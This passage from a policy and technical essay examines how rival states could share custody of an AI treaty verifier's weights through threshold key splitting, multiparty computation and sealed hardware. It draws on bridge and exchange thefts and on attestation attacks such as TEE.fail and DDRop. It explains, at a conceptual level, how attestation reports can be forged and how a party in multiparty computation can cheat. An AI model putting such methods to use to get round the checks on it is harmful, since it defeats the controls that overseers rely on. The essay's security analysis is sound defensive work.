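0.05 × (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 0.011,

or one in 88. If a forgotten permission means that the fifth share falls with the four, the first break-in is enough, and the chance is one in 20.

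| How the nine holders fall | Chance of theft if the thief needs five | Chance of theft if the thief needs eight |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3 billion |
| Four together, the rest independently | 1 in 88 | 1 in 670,000 |
| Five together, the rest independently | 1 in 20 | 1 in 42,000 |

Every row assumes the same invented 5 per cent chance that any given holder is compromised. An inspector who rated the security of each of the nine sites would therefore give the same ratings to a scheme that fails once in 30,000 years and one that fails once in 20 years.

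By this arithmetic, Ronin's move to a threshold of eight looks like good protection against theft. Even with five linked holders, it makes theft slightly less likely than a threshold of five would with nine independent holders. But it also makes access less reliable. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind or got stuck. If each validator were out of action 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a threshold of eight would leave the bridge unusable for about 26 days a year, compared with less than 20 minutes for a threshold of five. A threshold of eight would also let anyone who controlled two validators block every withdrawal.

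### Multichain and Bybit

Multichain, another bridge, suffered both theft and blocked access because its supposedly separate key servers depended on one man. The user agreement promised that these servers were "incapable of one-person control", according to the claimant in the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024).

In July 2023, Multichain's team said that all the key servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, Zhaojun, which nobody else on the team could use. According to the team's statement, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance republished, they learned this after Chinese police took him from his home on 21 May, along with his computers, phones and hardware wallets. Some customers' transfers got stuck, and the engineers could not log in to the key servers. On 7 July somebody moved customers' money to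 unknown addresses, and it remains unclear who. The Singapore High Court put the amount at more than $127 million, though it relied mainly on the claimant's account because Multichain did not take part in the case.

Thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 without stealing any signer's key. Moving money out of one of its offline wallets required three signatures, but all the signers used the same web application, supplied by Safe. They approved what looked like a routine transfer but gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) reported that day that it had lost more than $1.5 billion and that the attack had "masked the signing interface". In a second statement six days later, Bybit (2025) said that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to deceive the signers. The Safe team also traced the attack to a developer's compromised machine, according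 to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025).

CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, who was the last to sign, said all the signers had seen the same false display. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) found that the altered application worked normally for everybody except Bybit's signers. Some signing devices can show the true transaction on their own screens, but in a form that is easy to misread.

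As far as anyone knows, the signers were honest and kept their keys safe. They failed together because they shared one source of information about what they were approving. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) warns of the same problem in committees of AI agents, whose members can all be wrong if they read the same faulty evidence, however different they are.

If the verifier's key holders all relied on one screen at the site to see what their shares were about to unlock, they would be in the same position as the signers. Each should check the signed request, and the hash of the program that will receive the key, on a device brought from home. Separate sources of information also matter. In April 2026 attackers stole $292 million from a bridge called KelpDAO by feeding false data to the only verifier it required. In Ahmadvand and colleagues' model, a second verifier with its own data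 source would not have approved the transfer.

### Links between states

Forethought's proposal for sharing the key to a frontier model shows how alliances can undermine a threshold. Five of its nine founding members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Forethought chose them because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Decryption requires six of the nine shares, so the five allies can block it alone and need only one more share to carry it out. If each country independently had a 5 per cent chance of being compromised a year, again as assumed above, a thief would get six shares about once in 870,000 years. If the five allies were always compromised together, a thief would get them about once in 108 years.

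How independent the five are of one another depends on the threat. Their governments don't always agree on policy. New Zealand has kept out American nuclear-armed ships since the 1980s, and Canada stayed out of the invasion of Iraq in 2003. So a plan by all five to seize the weights might well leak or fall apart. But if all five used the same network for their shares, a hacker who got into it could steal the shares without any government's agreement.

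States with no alliance can still share a supplier, as Crypto AG's customers did, and whoever controls that supplier could compromise them all without winning over their governments. Buying software from different makers helps less than one might hope, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published what *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) calls the first large-scale test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, ran a million tests on them, and found that versions failed on the same tests much more often than independence would predict. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found in simulations that assuming flaws are independent overstates how much work an attacker must do, but does not distort two other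 measures of security.

Cloud storage could also link two neutral states. If N1 and N2 both kept their shares with a company based in A, a court in A might order the company to hand over both.

Publicly naming the key holders also exposes them to blackmail. IANA publishes the names of the people who hold the internet's root-key credentials, which helps the public trust the ceremonies but also helps blackmailers identify targets. N1 could split its share again among five officials and require any three of them to recover it. A blackmailer would then have to corrupt three people, but N1's own government could still order all five to cooperate. The officials are most exposed when they meet. If holders from all four states carry their shares into one building in N1, police who ignored the host agreement could seize every share at once. The holders could avoid this by sending their shares from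 home, encrypted so that only the inspected machine can read them.

### Counting separate actors

A and B could judge a scheme by the smallest number of separate actors who could reach the threshold together. They would list everyone who might obtain shares, including allies, suppliers and cloud companies as well as the official holders, note which shares each could get, and find the smallest group with enough shares. Ronin required five signatures, but one actor was enough because anyone inside Sky Mavis's systems could get all five. One was also enough at Bybit, which required three. For Forethought's list, two are enough if the Five Eyes act together, since they need only one more country.

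The idea resembles the Nakamoto coefficient, a measure that Srinivasan and Lee proposed for cryptocurrencies in *Quantifying Decentralization*. They split a currency into its essential parts, such as software, mining and ownership, counted how many entities someone would have to compromise to control each part, and took the lowest count. Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored one, because most users of each currency ran a single program. The security company Trail of Bits has also used the coefficient, as the smallest number of entities needed to disrupt a system.

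In the four-of-six arrangement, A and B hold two shares each and the neutrals hold one each. An outsider starts with no shares and A starts with two, so each needs a separate count. The table assumes that each state keeps all its shares in one place.

| Link between the holders | Separate break-ins an outsider needs | Other parties whose help A needs to open the weights without B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
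| N1 and N2 take orders from the same ally | 2 | 1 |
| N1 and N2 use one cloud company that A can compel | 2 | None |
| All four use software with the same exploitable flaw | 1 | None, if A finds the flaw |

Even without any links, an outsider needs only two break-ins, one in A and one in B, because each gives them two shares. If A and B each kept their two shares in separate buildings with separate staff, an outsider would need four break-ins.

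### Can independence be measured?

The count is only as accurate as the list behind it. Srinivasan and Lee admitted that their result depended on which parts of a currency they included. Counting the founder as essential gave Ethereum a score of one, and counting by country gave Bitcoin a score of one, because China could have shut down most of the mining. States also have better reasons than cryptocurrency companies to hide their links. Someone who listed the owners of Ronin's validators would have counted two actors, Sky Mavis and any one other, and would have found that the true number was one only by checking the permissions.

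The objection is correct that nobody can prove the key holders are independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) treats different identities and providers as hypotheses about independence, which seems right. But finding another link between holders can only lower the count of independent holders. A count of one is therefore a good reason to reject a scheme, while a count of four is weak evidence that the scheme is safe.

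Some evidence suggests that such checks find real problems. Ahmadvand and colleagues score a bridge partly on whether its verifiers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other network, using the worst of the four answers. Their catalogue includes 29 hacks that resulted from how people had set up a bridge, and in 21 of them public records showed a serious weakness beforehand. Those weaknesses include many besides a lack of independence, and the researchers built their checks from the same hacks, which makes the result look better than it should. Public records showed no such weakness in the other eight. In two of these, at Mixin and AFX, an operator held the signing keys in one place, which a count of separate actors needs to detect.

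A and B would have to ask the holders about links that don't appear in public records. Ahmadvand and colleagues give verifiers a low score if nobody can establish who they are, and A and B could likewise treat any holder that won't name its suppliers as linked to the others. But the holders would have a fair reason to refuse. After the theft, Sky Mavis kept the names of some of its security firms secret so that attackers could not get an overview of its defences. A joint inspection team from A and B could examine each holder's contracts in private, but this would show two intelligence services how the neutrals protect their shares.

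Drills would help find technical links between key holders. With a holder's consent, testers could start with full control of its computers and see whether they could reach another holder's share. Such a drill at Sky Mavis could have found the Axie DAO permission. Drills would not reveal political links, such as N1's government secretly taking instructions from A.

A and B may not need to find neutrals that both believe to be free of political links. Each could choose one and assume that the other side controls the other neutral. In the four-of-six arrangement, even if A controls N1 and B controls N2, each side has only three shares, so neither can steal the weights without a share from the other side. But either side could stop the verifier from being loaded by withholding its three shares. A and B would probably accept that only if they feared theft more than delay.

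## Running the model while it stays split

The weights become readable once the key holders combine their shares and load the model, no matter how carefully A and B choose the holders. Multiparty computation (MPC) avoids this by using cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's secret inputs. Each party keeps one piece of every weight, and together they compute the verifier's answer without reassembling any weight. A and B could then both use the verifier without either having a full copy of it.

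The two states could split the evidence in the same way. A's computer would divide every number in its logs into two random-looking pieces and send one to B, which would learn nothing from it. The logs could then stay secret without a guarded room or a host that both sides trust not to read them.

### Adding and multiplying in pieces

Real systems usually keep only the remainder after dividing by 2<sup>64</sup>. Dividing by 100 works the same way and is easier to follow, so here 107 becomes 7 and −28 becomes 72.

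Suppose one of the verifier's weights is 7 and the model has to combine it with a 5 from the logs. A holds 62 as its piece of the weight and B holds 45. These add up to 107, and only the last two digits count, which gives 7. Whoever split the weight picked the 62 at random, so each piece alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the weight is. For the 5, A holds 31 and B holds 74.

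To add the two numbers, each party adds its own pieces, without sending the other anything. A gets 93, and B gets 119, which becomes 19 because only the last two digits are kept. Together these make 112, which becomes 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

Multiplication is harder, because (62 + 45) × (31 + 74) includes 62 × 74, and nobody holds both numbers. The usual solution is a triple of random numbers a, b and c, where c = a × b. A helper called a dealer splits the triple between A and B beforehand. The triple here is small only to keep the arithmetic short.

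| | A's piece | B's piece | Total (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Number from the logs | 31 | 74 | 5 |
| a | 90 | 12 | 2 |
| b | 40 | 63 | 3 |
| c = a × b | 25 | 81 | 6 |

1. Each party subtracts its piece of a from its piece of the weight and sends the result to the other. A sends 72 and B sends 33, so both learn that the weight minus a is 5. Call this d.
2. They do the same with b and the number from the logs. A sends 91 and B sends 11, so both learn that the difference, e, is 2.
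3. The product they want is (d + a) × (e + b), which equals c + d × b + e × a + d × e. Each party puts its own pieces into this formula, and only A adds d × e, so that it counts once. A gets 25 + 200 + 180 + 10 = 415, or 15. B gets 81 + 315 + 24 = 420, or 20.
4. The pieces 15 and 20 add up to 35, which is 7 × 5.

Knowing that d is 5 doesn't help A find the weight, because A doesn't know a. But the dealer knows a, and could reveal the weight by telling A what a is. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes a dealer that never sees the inputs and doesn't collude with either party. N1 could be the dealer without holding a piece of the weights. A and B could also make the triples themselves, using slower cryptography. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication, because using it twice would reveal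 the difference between two secrets.

### Why the non-linear steps are slow

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix products, which consist of multiplications and additions. The parties can disguise a whole matrix at once and exchange it in one batch of messages. But between the matrix products, a transformer (the usual design for language models) has steps that need comparisons, exponentials and division. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one.

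An ordinary chip reads a number's sign from a single bit, but when the number is split, A and B must cooperate to find out whether it is negative. Suppose the numbers 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, so that 93 means −7, and A's piece of a weight is 62. If B's piece is 45, the sum is 107, which wraps around to 7. If B's piece is 31, the sum is 93, so the weight is −7. A sees 62 in both cases and can't tell the sign alone.

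The fastest recent systems have the dealer prepare a pair of keys for every comparison. The parties disguise the number, reveal the disguised version to each other, and each applies its own key to it. Their two results combine to give the answer. In Pentyala and colleagues' system, each key takes up more than a kilobyte, and replacing a negative number with zero takes three rounds of messages. A party can't start the next round until the other's message arrives, so each round takes at least as long as the network delay.

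That system won a 2026 competition for predicting how drugs bind to proteins. It ran a model with 800,000 weights on two H100 workstations in about 9 milliseconds per prediction, averaged over large batches, but kept only the drug secret. Pentyala and colleagues calculated that hiding the protein and the weights as well would raise the data each server sends per prediction from 0.5 to 41.5 megabytes, and the number of rounds from 37 to 90. Published times for cryptographic systems that treat the weights as public can therefore be much shorter than A and B should expect.

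### Prying, cheating and honest majorities

Most of the fast systems assume that the parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Two hospitals might accept that assumption, but A and B should not, because a party that departs from the protocol can change the answer without knowing a single weight. Suppose the verifier's last step produces a score, with a positive score meaning "broken". If the score on B's logs is 12 and B secretly adds 70 to its piece, the total becomes 82, which stands for −18, and the verifier clears B.

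Protocols designed to withstand cheating attach a check to every number. The check is the number times a multiplier that neither A nor B knows, and each of them holds a piece of the number and a piece of the check. If B adds 70 to its piece of the number, it must also add 70 times the multiplier to its piece of the check to avoid detection, and it can only guess that amount. The guess will almost certainly be wrong when the numbers are of realistic size, and A will then stop before accepting the answer.

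These protections require more computing and more messages, and researchers are still working to reduce both. In *LightShark*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) presented a cheat-resistant version of a comparison method whose keys are half the usual size. They named Shark, from 2025, as the best earlier system for two parties who may cheat.

Other protocols save work by assuming an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the parties follow the protocol. Two rivals can't rely on this, because if one cheats, only half of the parties are honest.

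Adding N1 as a third party makes an honest majority possible. The protocols then need less computation and communication, and engineers can design some to finish even if one party quits. But the safety of the weights then depends on N1's independence. In the 2023 system PUMA, for example, each weight is the sum of three pieces and each party holds two of them, so any two parties have all three. If N1 secretly worked for A, N1 and A could rebuild every weight and read B's logs, and B might never know.

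A and B would do better with a protocol that protects each party even if all the others cheat. Neither would then have to trust N1 with a piece of the weights. But A could still receive B's piece of the answer and then refuse to send its own. Cryptographers have proved that two parties can't rule this out in general. N1 could help by collecting both pieces and announcing the result to everyone, and it would see only one word.

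Adding parties also slows the calculation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time to run small models from under a second to several seconds, not counting network delay.

### From minutes to seconds

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) were the first to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, under MPC. They reported that their system, *PUMA*, took about five minutes to produce each token. It hid both the weights and the input, but it assumed that at most one of the three parties would try to learn the hidden data and that all three would follow the protocol.

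By 2026 graphics processors had reduced this to seconds. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, June 2026) compared its system with Sigma, the previous leader, on two RTX PRO 6000 cards, one for each party.

| System | Model | Tokens of input | Machines | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | 8 | Three 128-thread servers | 200 seconds |
| Sigma (rerun in 2026) | LLaMA-7B | 64 | Two graphics cards | 10.9 seconds |
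| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B | 64 | Two graphics cards | 8.9 seconds |
| Sigma (rerun in 2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | Two graphics cards | 12.5 seconds |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | Two graphics cards | 10.6 seconds |

The improvement since PUMA is real but smaller than the table suggests. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, and they don't count the dealer's work. For the 64-token run on LLaMA-7B, the dealer needed another five seconds and produced 134 gigabytes of single-use keys. Their system also assumes that the parties don't cheat.

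The two cards also had a very fast connection. In the test on BERT-base, a much smaller model with about 110 million weights, each card sent data at roughly 7 gigabytes per second, and a pass over 128 tokens took 1.1 seconds. Ma and colleagues did not test a long-distance link, but they projected that the same pass would take 9.9 seconds over a wide-area network running at 400 megabytes per second with a round-trip delay of 4 milliseconds.

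Light in a glass fibre can reach a city 400 kilometres away and return in four milliseconds. Rival capitals may be 10,000 kilometres apart, so a round trip between them would take at least 100 milliseconds. One BERT-base pass needs about 1,100 rounds, a figure inferred from the published projections, so the parties would spend nearly two minutes waiting for messages. They could avoid the delay by putting both machines in one building in N1, but anyone who seized the building would have both sets of pieces.

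With homomorphic encryption, one computer instead calculates directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer, with no messages back and forth during the calculation. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, ran Llama 3 8B on 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Such systems usually encrypt only the input. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, say that their server holds the weights in readable form, unprotected. Encrypting only the input could help under sole custody, because A could run the model on B's logs without being able to read them, but A would still have the weights. Encrypting the weights too would make the matrix products much slower, and somebody would have to hold the decryption key. These systems are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and in November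 2026 an AI model found a new quantum attack on some problems of this type. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack is far from practical against the current American standards, but researchers will probably improve it.

### How long a trillion weights would take

None of these tests went beyond eight billion weights, so any figure for the verifier is a long extrapolation. Suppose that:

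- the verifier reads 10,000 tokens of evidence and answers with one word;
- each extra token takes 0.075 seconds on a seven-billion-weight model, as in the FuseFSS runs with 32 and 64 tokens;
- the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, and a trillion is about 143 times seven billion.

One verdict would then take

0.075 × 10,000 × 143 ≈ 107,000 seconds,

or about 30 hours, if each party had a single card with enough memory. No such card exists. A piece of a one-byte weight takes up eight bytes when the system works with remainders of 2<sup>64</sup>, so each party would have to store eight terabytes, which would fill 100 H100s. If 100 cards could divide the work perfectly, the 30 hours would shrink to less than 20 minutes, but the messages between the parties would prevent that.

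A more efficient model design might shorten the running time. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made such a model 63 times larger while its running time rose only 15.2 times. A similar saving would reduce the 30 hours to about seven. The parties must also hide which experts the model uses, because this reveals something about the evidence.

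The actual time would be longer because the estimate leaves out hiding the weights, checking for cheating and sending messages over long distances. Softmax also takes disproportionately longer as the input grows. If the verifier has to write out its reasoning, it needs a separate pass for every token. At five seconds per pass on the smaller model, a thousand tokens of reasoning would take the verifier about eight days. The dealer would probably also have to deliver hundreds of terabytes of keys for each verdict. A realistic total is between several hours and a few weeks.

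Running the model this way seems fast enough for an agreement under which the verifier occasionally judges whether a new model is too dangerous. If A and B ask only a few questions a month, they can wait a day or even a week for each answer. A slow run would expose the weights for longer on an ordinary computer, but here they are never readable. Daily checks on 82 data centres would be impractical, because at 30 hours each they would need more than 100 installations running at once. The method is also too slow for a crisis, when the governments need an answer within a day.

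A larger difficulty is that nobody has shown a cheat-resistant system working at this size. A and B would be relying on new, complicated software, and a mistake in it could leak the weights or corrupt a verdict. They could reduce the risk by starting with a small model. On the same assumptions, one with seven billion weights could read the 10,000 tokens in about 12 minutes. But anyone can already download models of that size, so hiding the weights would achieve little. For now, MPC looks more useful for protecting the logs than for protecting a frontier model.

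### Collusion, altered pieces and vetoes

If the engineering works, MPC protects better against theft between rivals than a split key does. A technician who copies everything in A's machine gets only random-looking numbers. A can rebuild the weights only if B hands over its pieces, and B has strong reasons not to. Each state can also build its own machine and write its own software, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

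To steal the weights, an outsider would have to break into both machines. This may be easier than stealing two key shares from safes, because the machines must be connected whenever the verifier runs. A and B can make this harder by replacing the pieces regularly, as they can with key shares.

MPC doesn't protect weights that somebody already has in full, such as the original in A's laboratory or a copy kept by the machine that first splits them. The model's answers can also reveal information, and Dong and colleagues note that their system doesn't prevent attacks that use those answers. A verifier that gives a few one-word answers a month reveals very little in this way.

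Protection against unilateral modification depends on the protocol. If it has no checks, B can alter its pieces or the final score undetected. Checks will let A catch almost any alteration, but A can respond only by stopping the computation. Third countries would then see a failed verifier and two governments blaming each other. The checks also don't establish that the logs are genuine. A could feed in invented logs unless the computation also compared them with hashes that A had signed earlier, which would take more time.

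Denial of access is the main weakness. With two parties, A and B, either can stop the verifier by switching off its own machine. Adding a third party removes A's veto only if that party and B could also rebuild the weights without A. A split key has the same limit. But an ordinary run of the model under a split key leaves readable weights in a machine that somebody controls, whereas under MPC the weights become readable only if enough parties deliberately pool their pieces.

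## Running the model in sealed hardware

Multiparty computation never exposes the weights, but a verifier with a trillion weights could need hours or weeks for each verdict. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is much faster. It is a region of a processor meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering the code and data inside. The weights are readable within that region, so the model runs at nearly its normal speed. If the hardware works as intended, A could own the building, the server and the power supply and still be unable to copy the weights or to swap the model undetected.

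### How the processor keeps its owner out

Suppose the encrypted verifier is on a server in A, and somebody whom both governments accept holds the key. Loading the model takes five steps:

1. The server's processor sets aside a protected region of memory. It encrypts everything there with a key that A's operating system and technicians never get.
2. The processor loads the program that will run the verifier and computes the program's hash, called a measurement.
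3. It signs a report giving the measurement and its own protected state. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker, so anyone can check that a genuine chip signed the report. This is attestation. The AI chips in the server produce a similar report.
4. The key holder compares the reports with an agreed policy. If they match, it encrypts the verifier's key so that only this protected region can open it, and sends it.
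5. The program decrypts the weights inside the region, checks their hash and starts work.

B can check the reports from its own capital, so it doesn't need inspectors on site to find out which program A loaded. B can also encrypt its logs so that only the protected region can decrypt them. This would remove one of B's main objections to sole custody, which is that A could read the logs.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

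A company that leases its model to a customer has much the same problem as A and B. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presented a trial system, built with the start-up Mithril Security, that ran a model on an untrusted borrower's Intel processors. The system was meant to stop the borrower from reading the weights or removing the owner's off switch. The institute suggested that a country like the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way.

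A more detailed release policy, the Weight Custody Manifest, appeared in September 2026. It is an open standard from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in protected hardware (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the programs allowed to receive the key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by an OPAQUE executive, both the model's builder and its custodian sign the manifest. For the verifier, A and B would both sign, so neither could approve a new program alone.

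A service called a key broker applies the policy. It sends the server a random challenge that works only once, so the server can't reuse an old report. It checks the signatures, the measurements and whether anyone has revoked the chips' certificates before it releases the key. The server must renew its permission at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop answering and wipe the key.

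OPAQUE reported running this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the model's program together as ordinary software, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. In the executive's own trial, the broker released the key to a program with the approved measurement and refused one with a different measurement. The 91 accompanying checks also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and leave out the cryptographic checks on the AI chip. These results show that the policy's logic works, but they do not show whether real hardware keeps the weights secret.

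The manifest also can't make a bad program safe. If A and B approve a program that can export the weights, the sealed copy can export them too, so their engineers would have to inspect the program closely before signing. Whoever runs the broker holds the verifier's key, which would move the custody problem to another machine unless the two governments split the key.

### How much slower the model runs

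Several teams have run the same language models with and without protection. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues tested ordinary Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 AI chip (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Wang, Waqas and Smith rented an H100 in Google's cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, which sells protected computing, used the newer B200 (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

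| Test | Hardware | Model | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor | Llama 2 | 5–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel processors | Llama 2 | 12–24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B | 15% and 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four and eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% and about 3% |

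Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide the difference between the normal and slower speeds by the slower speed. The table gives that difference as a percentage of the normal speed.

The low B200 figures depend on careful tuning. Every command that the main processor sends to the AI chip passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds. In a small test program that sent 181 commands for each word, protection made each word take 2.4 times as long. When the engineers recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one, each word took only 4 per cent longer than without protection. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30 to 40 per cent with untuned software, and also when a model reads a lot and writes little, as the verifier would. With losses of that size, a verdict that normally takes a minute would still take less than two.

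Size is no longer much of an obstacle either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, identified the lack of support for several AI chips working together as the main limitation of Nvidia's protection. By June, Asad and Grunseid had tested eight B200s in one protected server, with the traffic between them encrypted. Each chip has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight could easily hold the verifier's terabyte. The researchers measured only the overhead of the protection and assumed that the protection was secure.

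### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues seriously weakened that security. In *TEE.fail*, they extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a valid report for any program on any computer, even an unprotected one. They also took signing keys from a protected program on an AMD server.

The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

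The researchers also defeated Nvidia's attestation, without breaking into an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, then ran AI programs without any protection while passing Nvidia's check. An AI chip's report is of little use if the processor next to it can be made to misreport which machine they are in.

If A did this to the verifier's server, the broker would receive a perfect report and send the key to an ordinary computer. A could then copy the weights, or run an altered model under the approved model's name, and B would see nothing wrong. As Pogorelec notes about the manifest, a valid signature can't show whether the signer is the chip or somebody who has taken the chip's key. The stolen key could come from any chip of the same kind, unless the policy names the individual processors that may receive the weights. Chuang and colleagues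 recommend such a list, and A and B could easily keep one because they need only one or two servers. The list wouldn't help against a custodian who attacks a listed processor.

Intel's public response, *TEE.fail* (2025), said the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and announced no fix. Intel also told the researchers that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing chips, so those chips will remain vulnerable.

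The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The companies' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. A bank that rents a server from Google mostly wants protection from hackers and other customers' software, and it can rely on Google's guards to keep strangers away from the machines. B can't rely on A's guards because it is worried about A itself.

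### New attacks and fixes in 2026

Chip makers do repair flaws that attackers can exploit through software. In August, Intel (2026) issued an update for one such flaw in the protected mode of its Xeon 6 processors. In November, researchers at ETH Zurich published *Mior* (2026), an attack on AMD's protected mode that requires control of the server's start-up software. It let them read and change protected memory, and make the report for a malicious program describe a harmless one. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that the memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. AMD had listed new firmware in August but did not plan to give server makers their part of the fix until December.

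A delay like that would be awkward for A and B. Their policy would name the approved firmware, so both governments would have to sign each update. If either withheld its signature, the verifier would have to run with a published flaw or stop.

No comparable fix exists for physical attacks, and a stronger attack appeared in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 worth of parts that somebody can install in a server in minutes. After that one visit, the attacker can do everything else through software. On Intel servers, the researchers read a protected program's memory and then restored it, so the program's attestation still looked normal. This worked only in the default protected mode, but they could forge attestation reports even in Intel's stricter mode. They say those who might get the necessary physical access include data centre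 staff, anyone who handles the parts in transit, and governments that use legal powers to demand entry.

Attestation also shows which software is running, but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attacks in which a customer checks a genuine protected server, but the connection is redirected and the customer encrypts data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. B might therefore check the genuine server in A but send its logs to a compromised one.

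Intel has designed a partial remedy, in which a building's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the company Ritual, the tools for this were not yet available. B would have little reason to trust a statement signed by A alone, but guards from both states could sign it together.

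### A state as custodian

There are three arguments against relying on sealed hardware alone. A state custodian can open the machine whenever it likes, today's chips aren't guaranteed to resist tampering once it does, and trusting any attestation report requires trusting a company under one rival's law.

The vendors' own statements settle the point about the chips. A state would also have far more access to the hardware than the teams in the published research had. Those university teams needed parts worth a few hundred dollars, and TEE.fail required about 15 minutes with the machine, according to the forum post. A could keep the server for years, have its own chip engineers study it, and practise first on identical machines, which anybody can buy. A neutral host such as N1 could do the same if it had the server to itself.

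The risk from the chip maker is harder to judge. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if the United States is one of the rivals, its government might order a chip maker to hand over signing keys or approve a doctored update. The forum post argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the chips they sell, but calls this speculative. It also notes that the American government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records, in 2023. Those letters cover only certain customer records, so the government would probably need some other legal power to obtain a signing key.

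China publicly raised this kind of suspicion on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the company's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor that would allow remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer published a longer denial, arguing that a hidden kill switch would help hackers.

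The episode is poor evidence that American chips contain backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia had a strong commercial reason not to build a backdoor, because its discovery would have ruined the company's sales abroad. But Nvidia could not prove that its chips had none, and the lawmakers' proposals were real. Washington can also act on a company quickly, as it did in June 2026 when one letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The objection holds even if every chip maker is honest, because a Chinese government that questioned the H20 would hardly accept Nvidia's signature as its only assurance about a treaty verifier, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

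Baker and colleagues suggest that states that don't trust a chip's vendor might revoke its keys and have a verifier they choose approve the chip's software instead. If A and B did this, the vendor could no longer approve a doctored update, but anything it had already built into the silicon would remain.

### Guards, enclosures and other chips

Guards from both states would mainly reduce the risk that someone physically tampers with the server to steal the weights or forge reports. An attacker needs a few minutes inside the server to do this, and guards who watch it constantly can prevent that. They would have to start watching before the server arrives, because someone could fit a device during shipping. Guards can't stop attacks that use a software flaw or a key that the chip maker has given away.

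An enclosure that erases the decryption keys when somebody opens it would protect the weights even if the guards failed. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in small devices of this kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips, containing an extra processor that enforces rules on how the chips are used. A group of states could set those rules jointly.

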